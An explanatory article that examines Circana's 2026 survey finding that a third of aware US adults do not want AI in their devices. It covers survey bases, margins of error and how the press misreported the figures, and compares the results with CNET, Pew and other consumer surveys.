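# Circana's finding that a third of consumers do not want AI in their devices

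## What "AI in a device" means and how surveys measure demand for it

Makers of phones, computers, speakers and household appliances now sell many of their products with artificial intelligence (AI) features, meaning software that answers questions, summarises text, alters photographs or takes spoken instructions. Market researchers have tried to measure whether buyers want these features. On 27 January 2026 the American firm Circana reported that about a third of the US adults who knew of AI in phones and other devices were not interested in having it in their own. The figure comes from a short press release, *Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don’t Want It* (2026), which draws on a longer report, *The Evolving Ecosystem*.

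### Circana and its device surveys

Circana sells market data to companies that make or sell consumer goods. It formed in August 2022, when Information Resources, Inc. (IRI), which tracked supermarket purchases, merged with the NPD Group, which covered electronics, toys, clothing and much else. Circana's *IRI and NPD Complete Merger* (2022) reports that the new company had more than 7,000 clients. It adopted the name Circana the following year, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive.

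The device surveys come from a practice called Connected Intelligence, which Circana inherited from NPD. NPD's *Voice Assistants, Operating Systems Look Set to Disrupt the Consumer Ecosystem* (2020) explains that sales data show what people bought, while Connected Intelligence finds out what they did with it afterwards. The practice's president, Eddie Hold, also helps clients shape their strategies, according to a staff profile, Circana's *Eddie Hold*. Circana's clients include device makers, and its January release ends with an analyst's advice on how marketers should present AI. Such a firm seems to have little to gain from exaggerating consumers' refusal, beyond publicity for its report.

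*The Evolving Ecosystem* predates the current wave of AI products. NPD collected the data for one edition in January and February 2020, when the main topic was voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. The edition that NPD (2022) announced two years later covered how phones, television streaming and smart speakers work together. Before the AI questions were added, the series had therefore mainly covered which devices people own and how they combine them.

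### The features a buyer met in early 2026

Apple calls its AI features Apple Intelligence. In September of the previous year, it had released many of them for its phones, tablets, laptops and watches (Apple, 2025). Live Translation translated text messages and phone calls as they happened. Visual intelligence let people search for an object on their screen, such as a pair of shoes, or ask questions about it. Other tools summarised text, found delivery details in shops' emails, drew pictures from written descriptions and, on the watch, gave spoken encouragement during workouts. The Photos app already had Clean Up, which removes distracting objects from pictures.

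Windows laptops came with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which has its own key on many recent keyboards. Shops sold some of these laptops as "AI PCs", meaning that they have a neural processing unit (NPU), a section of the chip that runs AI models.

The change was just reaching speakers. Amazon had been trying out Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant that runs on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), with tens of millions of customers in an early-access programme. It opened the service to all US customers in February 2026, after Circana's release. Prime members get Alexa+ as part of their membership, and other customers pay $19.99 a month for the full version (Amazon, 2026). The older Alexa handled short, formulaic requests. People can hold a conversation with Alexa+ over several days and use it to order a takeaway, book a restaurant or arrange a home repair.

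Appliances had the least AI to show. Their most familiar AI feature was voice control, which Circana treats as one of the first widely used forms of consumer AI. More than a third of smart-refrigerator owners used it. Across all devices, people mostly used voice control to play music, look things up and hear information to prepare for the day.

Much else on a phone also relies on AI, though few owners would call it that. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the engineering literature, counts facial recognition and the camera's ability to identify a scene among the common uses. *Accessible AI* (Hold, 2024), written for a business audience, similarly notes that consumers had lived for years with voice assistants and the algorithms that choose social media posts, so AI was already largely familiar to them. This makes demand hard to survey, because a person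 who unlocks a phone by face can sincerely tell an interviewer that they want no AI in it. Unless the questionnaire defines AI, respondents each use their own definition, and Circana's release did not include the wording of its question.

The range of features has grown considerably since. In June Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a more conversational assistant that can search a person's messages and emails and act inside apps. Users can now shift the perspective of a photograph after taking it, have Safari monitor a web page for a price drop, and let the Passwords app replace weak passwords automatically. The software came out on 14 September for recent models only. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* lists the iPhone 15 Pro as the oldest phone that can run Siri AI. Amazon has extended Alexa+ to its Fire TV devices and new tablets.

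Microsoft has recently given Windows users more choice about Copilot. Kashif (2026) noted in *20 Cool New Upgrades Your Windows 11 PC Is Getting In November* that Windows 11 users have been able to reassign the Copilot key since October. The company also plans to offer Copilot as an option in the Windows search box, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11*. Circana's respondents were judging an earlier, more limited set of features than the one on sale in December 2026, so their answers may be out of date.

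### Two meanings of "on-device AI"

Headlines about Circana's finding used "on-device AI" to mean AI features that come in a device. Engineers use the same phrase for AI that runs on the device itself. Wang and colleagues define on-device models as ones that process data locally, without needing to send it to a company's servers in the cloud.

Two iPhone features illustrate the difference. Live Translation uses the phone's own chips to translate a call. When someone asks the Image Playground app for a picture in the style of an oil painting, the app sends their description or photo to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which returns the picture over the internet. Apple offered both features in the autumn of 2025, and they look much alike to the user, who taps and waits briefly for a result. A headline writer would call both "on-device AI", though an engineer would use the term only for Live Translation.

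*AI in devices* covers any AI feature on a phone, computer, speaker, appliance or similar product, wherever the computing happens. *On-device processing* means running the AI model on the device's own chips, and *cloud processing* means sending the request to a company's servers, which run the model and return the answer.

Circana asked about AI in devices, and its release refers to AI "in smartphones and other technology devices" without distinguishing between processing on the device and in the cloud. Hold also included both in 2024, when he wrote of AI capabilities "via the cloud or devices" and gave image search, photo editing and voice commands as examples. Circana's figures therefore don't show that the third of consumers who reject AI in their devices would prefer cloud processing, though an engineer could infer that if the finding were described as a rejection of "on-device AI". Someone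 who objects to AI features because of privacy might mind on-device processing less, since the data can stay on the phone.

### What a survey percentage is a percentage of

Every percentage in a survey has a *base*, the group of respondents of which it is a share. Suppose a researcher asks 100 adults about AI in vacuum cleaners. Sixty have heard of it. Of those 60, 24 do not want it, and 12 of the 24 mention privacy as a reason. The researcher can report these answers in several ways, all of them correct:

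| | People | As a share of the 24 opposed | As a share of the 60 aware | As a share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not want it | 24 | – | 40% | 24% |
| Do not want it and mention privacy | 12 | 50% | 20% | 12% |

The 24 people who do not want AI in their vacuum cleaner are 24% of all 100 people, but 40% of the 60 who had heard of the product. "Half cite privacy" sounds like half the public, but it means 12 people in 100. Even the 24% figure does not show what the whole public thinks, because the other 40 people had never heard of the product and so could not have rejected it.

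In its 2020 announcement, NPD reported a 152% increase in the adoption of home automation products among households with smart speakers. According to a footnote, this figure compares them with "base households", apparently households in general, though the wording could be mistaken for growth over time. Two figures with the same base may still not be comparable. NPD reported in 2022 that 72% of smartphone owners used voice control on their phones, while Hold in 2024 put the figure for "voice prompts" at 52% of smartphone owners. Use of voice control may have fallen, but a change in the question seems at least as likely an explanation.

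The number of answers each person can give also changes the result. In a *multiple-response question*, people can choose as many answers as they like, so the percentages can add up to more than 100, as they do for the reasons Circana's respondents gave for not wanting AI. In the question Hold cited, by contrast, people with no interest in smart home products gave only their main reason. Cost came first with 21%, followed by doubts about usefulness at 18% and distrust of the products' security at 15%. If those people could have named every reason, all three shares would probably have been higher, and the order might have changed. A multiple-response question measures how widespread each worry is but not which one decided the matter, so a mild reservation that most people share can outrank an objection that a few people find decisive.

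### Who answers, and how far chance can move the result

Survey firms find their respondents in two main ways. For a *probability panel*, the firm invites people chosen at random from the whole population, for example from a list of postal addresses. For an *opt-in panel*, the firm takes volunteers and then weights their answers so that the group resembles the population. If the panel has too few people over 65, for example, each of their answers counts for more. Weighting can correct an imbalance in age, sex or region, because the census supplies the right proportions, but it works much less well for traits that no census records, such as ease with technology. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than other people, which could skew the results of a survey about AI.

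The *margin of error* expresses how far a result could stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 100 samples were drawn the same way, about 95 of them would give a result within that distance of the truth. The *n* in the formula is the size of the base, so the margin widens as the base shrinks. If the vacuum-cleaner survey were ten times as large, it would have 1,000 adults, with 600 aware of the product and 240 of those opposed to it. The share of aware adults who do not want the product (40% of 600) would have a margin of about 4 percentage points, and the share of opponents who mention privacy (50% of 240) would have a margin of more than 6. The formula also assumes random selection, so it does not account for the main danger with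 an opt-in panel, that the volunteers differ from everyone else.

Readers can make these calculations only if the firm publishes the numbers. The Consumer Technology Association, the US electronics industry's trade body, says in *2026 U.S. Consumer Technology Ownership & Market Potential* (2026) that it surveyed 4,286 adults online. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most 1.5 percentage points. Circana's release gives no sample size.

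All of these surveys record *stated preference*, which is what people say they want or would do, rather than their observed behavior. The two often differ. A person may tell an interviewer that they have no interest in AI in a phone, then buy a phone with many AI features because the camera is good or their old phone broke. Another may express interest in an AI feature and never open it.

### "I don't need it" and "it is too complicated"

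People turn down new technology for different reasons, and researchers have long used the *technology acceptance model* to distinguish two of them. Fred Davis, an American scholar of information systems, set out its central ideas in a 1989 article. *Perceived usefulness* is how far a person believes a technology would help with what they want to do. Davis was writing about office software, so he meant help with job performance. *Perceived ease of use* is how far the person believes using the technology would be free of effort.

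Davis tested both ideas on 152 users of four computer programs. In one study, people's ratings of a program's usefulness correlated with how much they said they used it at 0.63, and their ratings of its ease of use at 0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the other, he asked people to predict their future use, and the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59. People will put up with some difficulty in a program that does something they need, but they won't use a program just because it is easy. Davis relied on users' own reports and predictions, so his results are also a form of stated preference.

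In this model, a consumer who says "my phone already does what I need" is reporting low perceived usefulness, and one who says "AI sounds complicated" is reporting low perceived ease of use. Simpler menus or a tutorial might win over the second consumer, but the first would need a feature worth having. Worries about privacy and price fall outside both categories. The two categories also overlap. Davis's analysis indicated that ease of use may affect adoption largely by changing how useful people find a tool, since one that takes too much effort is not much help. Some of the people who say they do not need AI may have tried a feature, found it clumsy and given up.

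## What Circana found and how it was reported

Circana reported that 86% of US adults knew of AI in smartphones and other technology devices. Of those, 35% were not interested in having it in their own devices, while 65% were interested in AI features for at least one of the device types in the survey, most often the smartphone. Among aware adults aged 18 to 24, 82% were interested. Interest fell steadily with age, though Circana gave no figures for the older groups.

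The 35% and the 65% add up to 100%, so "not interested" almost certainly means not interested in AI on any of the device types. Someone who wants AI in a phone but not in a television, laptop or refrigerator counts as interested. The share of aware adults who do not want AI in a given device must therefore be at least 35%, and it is probably much higher for the less popular devices. Circana did not publish a breakdown by device.

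Circana uses stronger terms for these people as its release goes on. They are "not interested" in the first paragraph, then become "opposed consumers" and then "AI detractors" in the third. Some of them may well be hostile to AI, while others may simply have seen nothing on a list of devices that interested them. Circana's term "opposed consumers" includes both groups.

### The figures as shares of all adults

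The 35% is a share of the 86% of adults who had heard of AI in devices, so about 30% of all adults (0.35 × 0.86) knew of it and did not want it. About 56% were interested in it for at least one device, and the other 14% had not heard of it.

Nobody outside Circana knows how the 14% of adults who had never heard of AI would have answered. If all of them had welcomed it, 30% of all adults would be opposed and 70% interested. If none had, 44% would be opposed and 56% interested. So if the sample was sound, a majority of adults wanted AI in at least one device in either case.

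Circana also asked consumers who didn't want AI in their devices for their reasons. Nearly two-thirds said their devices already did what they needed, which Circana summarized as not needing AI. Circana gave no exact figure, so the table uses 65% for "nearly two-thirds."

| Reason for not wanting AI | Share of the opposed | Share of aware adults | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices already do what is needed | nearly two-thirds | 23% | 20% |
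| Privacy concerns | 59% | 21% | 18% |
| Unwilling to pay more | 43% | 15% | 13% |
| AI capabilities sound complicated | 15% | 5% | 5% |

The last column shows that about 18% of adults both reject AI in their devices and cite privacy. The share of all adults who worry about privacy is surely larger, since many people who are interested in AI features may have the same worry. Circana published reasons only for those opposed, so its figures cannot show how common these concerns are among everyone else.

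The four percentages add up to about 182, so many people must have given more than one reason. Of every 100 opposed consumers, 65 said they had no need of AI and 59 cited privacy. Those add up to 124, so at least about a quarter of the opposed must have given both reasons. The overlap could be as high as 59%.

This makes the release's subtitle a little misleading. Circana wrote that many consumers feel their devices meet their needs without AI, "while others have privacy concerns", as if these were separate groups. The overlap also limits what a company could gain by addressing privacy alone. At most 35% of opposed consumers, or about 11% of all adults, cited privacy without also saying they had no need for AI. Even if a phone maker resolved every privacy concern, the other 65% would still see no need for AI because their devices already do what they want.

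### Voice control and the advice to marketers

Circana also reported that people used voice control most on smartphones, followed by speakers, displays and glasses. It gave the smartphone figure as 75% "of voice users", but ranked the other devices by use among their owners. The 75% could therefore mean that three-quarters of people who use voice control talk to their phones, or that three-quarters of smartphone owners do.

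Earlier editions of the survey favour the first reading. In 2022 NPD found that 91% of smart-speaker owners used voice commands on their speakers, compared with 72% for smartphones. If the 2026 figures were shares of owners, voice use on speakers would have had to fall from 91% to below 75% in four years. More likely, phones come first because far more people own one. In that case the 75% cannot be compared with the older figures for smartphone owners.

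The share of opposed consumers who use voice control, perhaps without thinking of it as AI, would have been a more interesting figure, but Circana did not publish it.

In the release, Sara Rosenman, a senior analyst in the Connected Intelligence practice, called AI "more of a nice-to-have feature, as opposed to a core decision driver". She argued that voice control had caught on as an enhancement that gave people new uses for their phones and speakers, and that marketers should likewise present AI as one of a product's "perks" rather than as a product. She added that companies first need to establish trust and what the main functions are.

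Hold had given similar advice in 2024, recommending that device makers stress how AI resembles technology people already know. Hold also predicted that AI would stop distinguishing one product from another as more brands built it in. An older copy of the same article lists Rosenman as its author, which may explain the similarity. The idea that AI does not drive purchases was therefore circulating at Circana well before the 2026 survey. It may be right, but Circana did not publish any figure on purchase decisions to support it.

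Selling AI as a perk would address some objections better than others. If the features come at no extra charge, the 43% who do not want to pay more have less reason to object. People who say their phones already do everything they need might mind the features less, but would still have no reason to use them. A free feature can collect as much personal data as a paid one, so the advice does little for the 59% who cited privacy unless companies also earn the trust that Rosenman mentions.

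### What Circana has not published

Circana did not say how many people it surveyed, when it surveyed them, how it found them or what it asked. The copy of the release distributed through GlobeNewswire has the same text and no note on method. No public document appears to give these details.

Circana seems to leave out survey details regularly. In a September release on phone insurance, Circana (2025) reported that 33% of smartphone owners buy an extended warranty or insurance, again without giving the number of owners surveyed, the dates or the questions. NPD had given slightly more detail, reporting the months of fieldwork for the 2020 and 2022 editions of *The Evolving Ecosystem*, but no sample size for either.

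Like the CTA, Pew Research Center publishes such details. Its *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) gives the exact survey dates, describes the question order and directs readers to the full wording.

In its older releases, NPD, Circana's predecessor, announced results about three to four months after it finished collecting data. A similar delay before 27 January 2026 would put Circana's fieldwork in the autumn of 2025, around the time Apple released its new features and before Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US. This is only an inference from NPD's past practice.

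The sample size matters most for the ranking of the reasons. Suppose that Circana surveyed 1,000 adults chosen at random. About 860 would have been aware of AI in devices, and the 35% who were not interested would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the finding of roughly a third would be fairly secure. But only about 300 people would have been in that group, and the margin for each of the three most common reasons would be between 5 and 6 points. The margin for "sounds complicated" would be about 4 points, because fewer people gave that answer. The 6-point gap between lack of need and privacy concerns is about the size of the margin on either figure.

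Comparing the two margins is a rough test, because the same people answered both questions. The margin for the gap itself depends on how many people gave both reasons. If *a* is the share who said they had no need, *b* the share who cited privacy, *c* the share who gave both, and *n* the number of opposed consumers, the margin is

1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − 2*c* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*).

With 300 opposed consumers, if the smallest possible share, 24%, gave both reasons, the margin of error for the gap between them is about 10 points. If the two answers were unrelated, 38% would have given both, and the margin would be about 8 points. In either case, privacy could have been the more common reason. The survey would reliably show that not needing AI was more common only if about 48% or more gave both reasons, meaning that about four out of five people who cited privacy also said they did not need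 AI.

A larger survey would settle whether "no need" or privacy was the top reason. A random sample as big as the CTA's 4,286 adults would include about 1,290 opposed consumers, and the margin of error for the gap between the two reasons would be under 5 points, however many people chose both. Circana may have surveyed that many people or more, in which case "no need" really was the top reason, but readers cannot tell. The order of privacy, cost and complexity is more certain. Cost trails privacy by 16 points and complexity trails cost by 28, so even a survey of 1,000 adults would be enough to separate them.

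These calculations account only for chance. If Circana used an opt-in panel, volunteers who were more comfortable with technology than most consumers could have inflated both the 86% awareness figure and the 65% interest figure.

Without the questionnaire, it is also hard to tell why a reason is missing from the results. BGR's *Many Users Don't Want AI On Their Devices For One Simple Reason* calls it interesting that the reasons people gave did not include the harm AI may do to the planet. But if Circana asked people to tick reasons on a list that left out the environment, nobody could have given that reason. The list may also have included it, but few people chose it and Circana did not publish that result.

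### From the press release to the headlines

The trade press covered the release quietly. Chain Drug Review's *Consumers recognize AI in devices, but resistance remains* closely paraphrased it for American pharmacy retailers. Wider coverage came after 4 February 2026, when Mat Piscatella, a Circana video games analyst, posted a passage from the release on the social network Bluesky. The passage gave the top two reasons for not wanting AI, but not the 35% or 65% figures.

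The post appears in PC Gamer's *One-third of consumers don't want AI on their devices, report finds*, and Gamereactor's *Consumers are increasingly aware of AI* credits PC Gamer. Other technology sites published their own versions, including Tom's Guide's *I simply do not need it*, SlashGear's *New Report Shows Just How Few Users Actually Want AI* and Tom's Hardware's *One-third of consumers reject AI on their devices*.

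Most of these articles reproduced Circana's percentages correctly, but the bases often went missing.

| | Who the 35% are a share of | Who the 65% are a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Circana | adults aware of AI in devices | adults aware of AI in devices |
| Chain Drug Review | not stated | adults aware of AI |
| PC Gamer | "consumers" (as "one-third", in the headline) | respondents "overall" |
| Tom's Guide | "U.S. consumers" | figure left out |
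| SlashGear | not stated | adults aware of AI |
| BGR | US consumers over 18 | people familiar with AI |
| Tom's Hardware | all respondents | all respondents |

The mistake is understandable, because Circana's own sentence depends on the words "of them", and its headline refers simply to "consumers". The CTA, using Census Bureau estimates, gives the US adult population as 267 million. On Circana's figures, about 80 million of them know of AI in devices and do not want it. Applying the 35% to all adults gives about 93 million, which is 13 million too many. Applying the 65% to all adults overstates the number of interested people by about 24 million. Making both mistakes amounts to assuming that the adults who had never heard of AI in devices would have divided the same way as the others.

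Several outlets also made the opposition sound firmer than Circana had. SlashGear wrote that people who were not interested wanted "absolutely nothing to do with it", and Tom's Hardware said they "reject" AI. The Tom's Guide headline put "I simply do not need it" in quotation marks, as though a respondent had said it, but the words closely follow Circana's summary of the answers. The same headline said a third of shoppers were "skipping" AI, which describes shopping behavior, although Circana had asked people what interested them.

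SlashGear's headline is the hardest to defend. It refers to "just how few" users want AI on their phones, although the article correctly reports that 65% of adults aware of AI want it on at least one device. Circana did not publish a figure for phones alone, but phones were the most popular choice.

News reports also changed the reasons people gave. BGR wrote that the main reason people did not want AI was that "they simply do not want it", and listed satisfaction with existing devices separately. Circana had treated these as one finding, and had said that people did not *need* AI. 112.ua's *Privacy and Cost Concerns Drive American Skepticism Toward AI Features* later listed privacy as the leading reason, at 59%. That error may have arisen because Circana wrote the share for the top reason in words, as "nearly two-thirds", so 59% was the highest numeral among the reasons.

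SlashGear and Tom's Hardware connected the survey with the cost of building AI. SlashGear cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry would need about $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return on its expected investments through 2030, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user, indefinitely. It then suggested, based on Circana's findings, that consumers were not eager to pay. The findings support this only for people who oppose having AI in their devices. The 43% who do not want to pay more amount to about 13% of adults, and Circana did not report whether any of the 65% who were interested in AI would pay for it.

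### Whether the headline was fair

Some readers complained that "most consumers are interested in AI in their devices" would have been just as true a headline. The release supports that claim as well as it supports "one-third don't want it". It would have needed the same qualification about people who were aware of AI, though on the arithmetic above it holds for all adults too. Neither Circana's headline nor those of the sites that followed it mentioned the 65% who were interested, so people who read only headlines would have learned only of the smaller group. PC Gamer's article corrected this impression by saying that the survey "does not reflect a more universal rejection of AI".

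There is still a fair case for Circana's headline. Manufacturers were adding AI to nearly every kind of device, so buyers who did not want it were getting it anyway, and it is useful to know how many of them there were. The 65% is also a generous measure of enthusiasm, because it includes anyone interested in AI for just one type of device, and being interested does not commit them to buying it. Circana's clients already believed in the product, so they probably had more to learn from people who were unconvinced. Even so, Circana had room for both numbers in the headline, and including them would have served everyone better. The same case cannot be made for SlashGear's phrase "just how few".

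### Whether the opposed consumers understand AI

Executives at AI companies often say that the public has been slow to accept AI because people do not understand it. Only 15% of the consumers who did not want AI in their devices said that it sounded complicated, and PC Gamer took this as evidence that the executives are wrong. Tom's Hardware also wrote that a lack of understanding was not behind the doubts, and Tom's Guide wrote that the rejection was "about value, not comprehension".

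The figure does count against one version of the executives' claim, that large numbers of people turn down AI because it baffles them. If that were so, more than 15% would probably have said that it sounded complicated. In the terms of the technology acceptance model, ease of use seems to be a minor obstacle here. Chain Drug Review went little further, concluding that cost and perceived value were larger hurdles than usability.

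But the answer records how complicated AI sounds to people, not how much they know about it. A person can find AI simple and still be mistaken about what it does. Someone who thinks that AI in a phone means a chatbot might say that their phone already does everything they need, without knowing that it could also translate a call or remove a stranger from a photograph. That person would be in the "no need" group because they lacked information. Someone who knew every feature on the list and wanted none of them would give the same answer, and Circana's figures cannot separate the two.

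Being "aware" of AI in devices does not settle it either, since a person can know of it from advertising alone. The 15% also excludes the 14% of adults who had not heard of AI in devices, who presumably knew least about it.

PC Gamer also suggested that the people who pay the most attention to AI are the most concerned about its harms. Circana's release included no measure of attention that could test this, and both the interested and the opposed had heard of AI in devices. To explain why interest falls with age, PC Gamer recalled parents whose video recorders flashed 12:00 for years because learning to set the clock was not worth the hassle. That explanation concerns ease of use, which PC Gamer had just dismissed as the reason for opposition overall. Circana did not break down the reasons by age, so complexity may put off many older people and very few young ones.

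To test the executives' claim, a researcher would have to find out what people know about the features, or explain the features to some of them and see whether their interest rises.

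## Other surveys: how many people want AI in their devices, and why others do not

### AI as a reason to buy a new phone

The technology news site CNET has surveyed American smartphone owners about AI in each of the past three years, using the polling firm YouGov. Respondents are asked what would motivate them to upgrade their phones and can choose several answers, as Notebookcheck noted of the first survey. In August 2024, 18% chose AI, according to CNET's *One Quarter of Smartphone Owners Don't See AI Features as Helpful* (2024). The share was 11% in May 2025 and 12% in the latest survey, which ran from 29 April to 1 May 2026. The top answers this year were price, at 55%, and battery life, at 52%, according to MacRumors' *Few Smartphone Owners Care About Foldables or AI, Survey Suggests* (2026).

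| Reason to upgrade | August 2024 | May 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | no figure | 62% | 55% |
| Longer battery life | 61% | 54% | 52% |
| More storage | 46% | 39% | 38% |
| Camera features | 38% | 30% | 27% |
| AI | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Smartphone owners surveyed | 2,387 | 2,129 | 2,407 |

The drop after 2024 attracted the most attention. CNET reporter Abrar Al-Heeti, in *Smartphone Buyers Care Even Less About AI Than They Did Last Year*, took it as a sign that phone makers were far more enthusiastic about AI than their customers. But some of the drop probably comes from a change in the answer options. CNET's 2024 results have no figure for price, which was the top answer in both later surveys, so price was probably not an option that year.

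Once people could choose price as a reason to upgrade, fewer of them chose the other reasons. Battery life, storage, cameras and AI each fell 7 or 8 points between 2024 and 2025. Apple World Today's *Just 13% of smartphone owners would consider upgrading* (2026) gives the full list for 2026, which has seven reasons besides AI that also appear in the 2024 results. Total mentions of those seven fell by a little under a quarter between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, AI would have fallen from 18% to about 14%. It fell to 12%, a slightly steeper drop than that of the other seven combined.

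The one-point rise in 2026 means even less, because chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 2 points in samples of this size. YouGov also draws its respondents from volunteers, so the whole series calls for the usual caution about opt-in panels. The low ranking of AI is less doubtful, since another survey of phone buyers put battery life first, price second and AI far behind, according to TechRadar's *Battery life just dethroned price as the biggest driver of smartphone purchases* (2026).

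CNET also asked owners what they thought of the AI on their phones, and their views became more negative between the first two surveys, in 2024 and 2025. The share who did not find AI features helpful and did not want more of them rose from 25% to 29%, and the share worried about privacy rose from 34% to 41%. Half were unwilling to pay extra for AI in 2025, up from 45%, and the share willing to pay fell from 6% to 3%, according to EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren't willing to pay* (2025).

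Those 29% are the nearest match to the people who told Circana they did not want AI in their devices, about 30% of all adults. The agreement is partly luck, because CNET asked only about phones and combined two opinions in one answer. A person might find today's features useless and still hope for better ones. Even so, CNET's figures lend some support to Circana's estimate.

Only 14% of phone owners found the features helpful and were excited to use more of them, as Al-Heeti reported. (EMARKETER gives 14% as the share who do not find them useful, apparently by mistake.) That leaves 57% who took neither side. Many of them may not have thought much about the matter, since one owner in five did not know how to use their phone's AI features and only 13% used AI on their phone to write or summarise text.

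An older poll looks worse for phone makers. In December 2024 SellCell, a marketplace for used phones, surveyed more than 2,000 owners of iPhones and Samsung Galaxy phones that could run the new AI features. According to TechRadar's *New survey suggests the vast majority of iPhone and Samsung Galaxy users*, 73% of the iPhone owners and 87% of the Galaxy owners felt AI added little or nothing to their phones. SellCell may benefit if people think the newest models are not worth buying. The iPhone features were also about two months old, and only 41.6% of the iPhone owners had tried them. If the 73% is a share of all the iPhone owners, as TechRadar presents it, at least 31% of them judged features they had never used. SellCell's *iPhone vs. Samsung* notes that Samsung had released its features seven months before Apple.

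### Why 65% can be interested when 12% would upgrade

Circana's 65% and CNET's 12% come from different questions, so they do not contradict each other. The table lists the questions, as the published accounts describe them, from least to most demanding.

| What people said | Who answered | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are interested in AI features on at least one type of device | US adults aware of AI in devices (Circana, 2026) | 65% | Openness to AI on some device |
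| AI is an important factor when they buy a phone | Owners of AI-capable iPhones and Galaxy phones (SellCell, 2024) | 48% and 24% | Influence on the choice of phone |
| They find AI features helpful and are excited to use more | US smartphone owners (CNET, 2025) | 14% | Enthusiasm for the features on offer |
| AI would motivate them to consider upgrading | US smartphone owners (CNET, 2026) | 12% | Influence on when to buy |
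| They are willing to pay extra for AI | US smartphone owners (CNET, 2025) | 3% | Value in money |

Someone who would quite like a television that suggests films counts towards Circana's 65%, but counts towards CNET's 12% only if they see AI as a reason to replace a phone. Few features are a reason for many people to do that. Only 27% of owners chose camera features in 2026 and 22% chose screen size, yet hardly anyone would buy a phone without a camera or a screen. A low figure on CNET's question therefore shows only that a feature would not lead most people to replace their phone, and they may still want it.

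In 2024, 44% of owners told CNET that they upgrade only when their phone breaks or needs replacing, so no new feature would prompt them to upgrade sooner. AI could still influence which phone they choose when the old one fails, which may be why SellCell's question about buying a phone drew many more favourable answers than CNET's question about upgrading. SellCell's figure may also be higher because its respondents all owned fairly recent, expensive models.

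About 97% of the adults YouGov surveyed in 2025 owned a smartphone, so the 12% of owners who would upgrade for AI are also about 12% of adults. On Circana's figures, about 56% of all adults are interested in AI on at least one device. Even if that group includes everyone who would upgrade for AI, those people are only about a fifth of it. The other four-fifths, roughly, are interested in AI but would not replace a phone to get it. This fits the view of Circana's Sara Rosenman that AI does not drive purchases.

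YouGov's polls on folding phones show how much wording can matter. In a 2024 poll of 1,002 American smartphone owners, 59% were interested in buying a foldable as their next phone. In YouGov's survey for CNET that August, 52% of smartphone owners had no interest in buying one, and only 13% were interested in doing so within the next two years. Two years later, 13% of owners said that a new concept such as a foldable would motivate them to consider upgrading. In August 2026, 75% of US adults were not interested in a folding iPhone, according to MacRumors' *75% of US Adults Aren't Interested in a Foldable iPhone* (2026).

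Circana's question about AI seems closest to the one that 59% answered favourably, since Circana asked about interest without giving a deadline or, as far as is publicly known, a price. So Circana's 65% is probably near the top of the range a fair survey could produce, and CNET's 12% near the bottom.

British surveys have asked about AI in general, not AI in devices, but they show a similar gap between what people would like and what they expect to do. In an April survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over (King's College London, 2026), 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in the future. At least 22% would therefore rather avoid AI but did not rule out using it. These people could truthfully say in one survey that they don't want AI in a phone and in another that they will probably use it.

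### The reasons people give

A better-documented survey is a useful check on the reasons Circana reported. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from Pew Research Center's probability panel from 17 to 23 February. Of the panel members Pew invited, 87% took part. The response rate falls to 3% when it counts everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had left it. Pew therefore still relies on weighting to correct for nonresponse, but it at least knows whom it approached and how many refused.

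Of the 5,119 adults, 2,502 did not use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers asked these people whether each of five possible reasons for not using them was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The table shows their answers alongside Circana's.

| Reason | Circana: opposed consumers | Pew: major reason for not using chatbots | Pew: major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need or no interest | nearly two-thirds | 60% | 83% |
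| Privacy | 59% | 54% | 78% |
| Inaccurate information | no figure | 45% | 75% |
| Unwilling to pay more | 43% | no figure | no figure |
| Too complicated, or not knowing how | 15% | 29% | 55% |
| Fear of being judged by others | no figure | 3% | 14% |

In both surveys, privacy comes a few points behind the top reason. The gap in Circana's survey could be due to sampling error, but the 6-point gap in Pew's almost certainly is not. Pew had 2,502 respondents, so the margin of error for the gap is at most about 4 points, however many people gave both reasons. Pew's result makes it more likely that Circana had the order right.

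The top reasons differ slightly, however. Circana's respondents said their devices already did what they needed, which explains why they did not want AI. Pew's respondents said "I'm not interested in using them," which may only restate that they don't use chatbots. Some of them may have lost interest because they distrust the answers or fear for their data. Pew's 60% is therefore weaker evidence that people see little use for AI than Circana's figure is, even though Pew's survey is better.

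The middle of the table reflects what each organisation asked or published. Many chatbots are free, and Pew did not offer cost as a reason. Circana published nothing about accuracy, although 45% of Pew's non-users called it a major reason. Someone whose phone summarises messages wrongly would have much the same complaint, so Circana may have missed an important objection or left it out of the release.

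Chatbots also differ from device features in that people have to seek them out, while a photo-editing tool or a summary of notifications may appear after a software update. People who avoid chatbots might not mind a feature that takes no effort, or might mind it more because they did not ask for it. Still, some of the people who told Circana that they did not want AI in their phones may have been thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots. Only 4% named the internet or technology in general, a category that includes phones and computers, and 2% named virtual assistants.

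In a more recent survey, from July 2026, the publisher Future asked 1,008 people what put them off chatbots. According to TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, the most common reason was privacy (32%), followed by a preference for human contact (31%) and being happy without AI (29%). Becoming dependent on AI worried 26%, and technical complexity put off 15%, the same share as in Circana's release. Future's percentages cover everyone surveyed, including the 70% who use chatbots, so most are lower than Circana's, which cover only consumers opposed to AI in their devices.

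Future's survey added environmental impact to its list of reasons this year. Circana's published reasons did not include it. Only 11% chose it, about the same share as the 10% who opposed AI on philosophical grounds.

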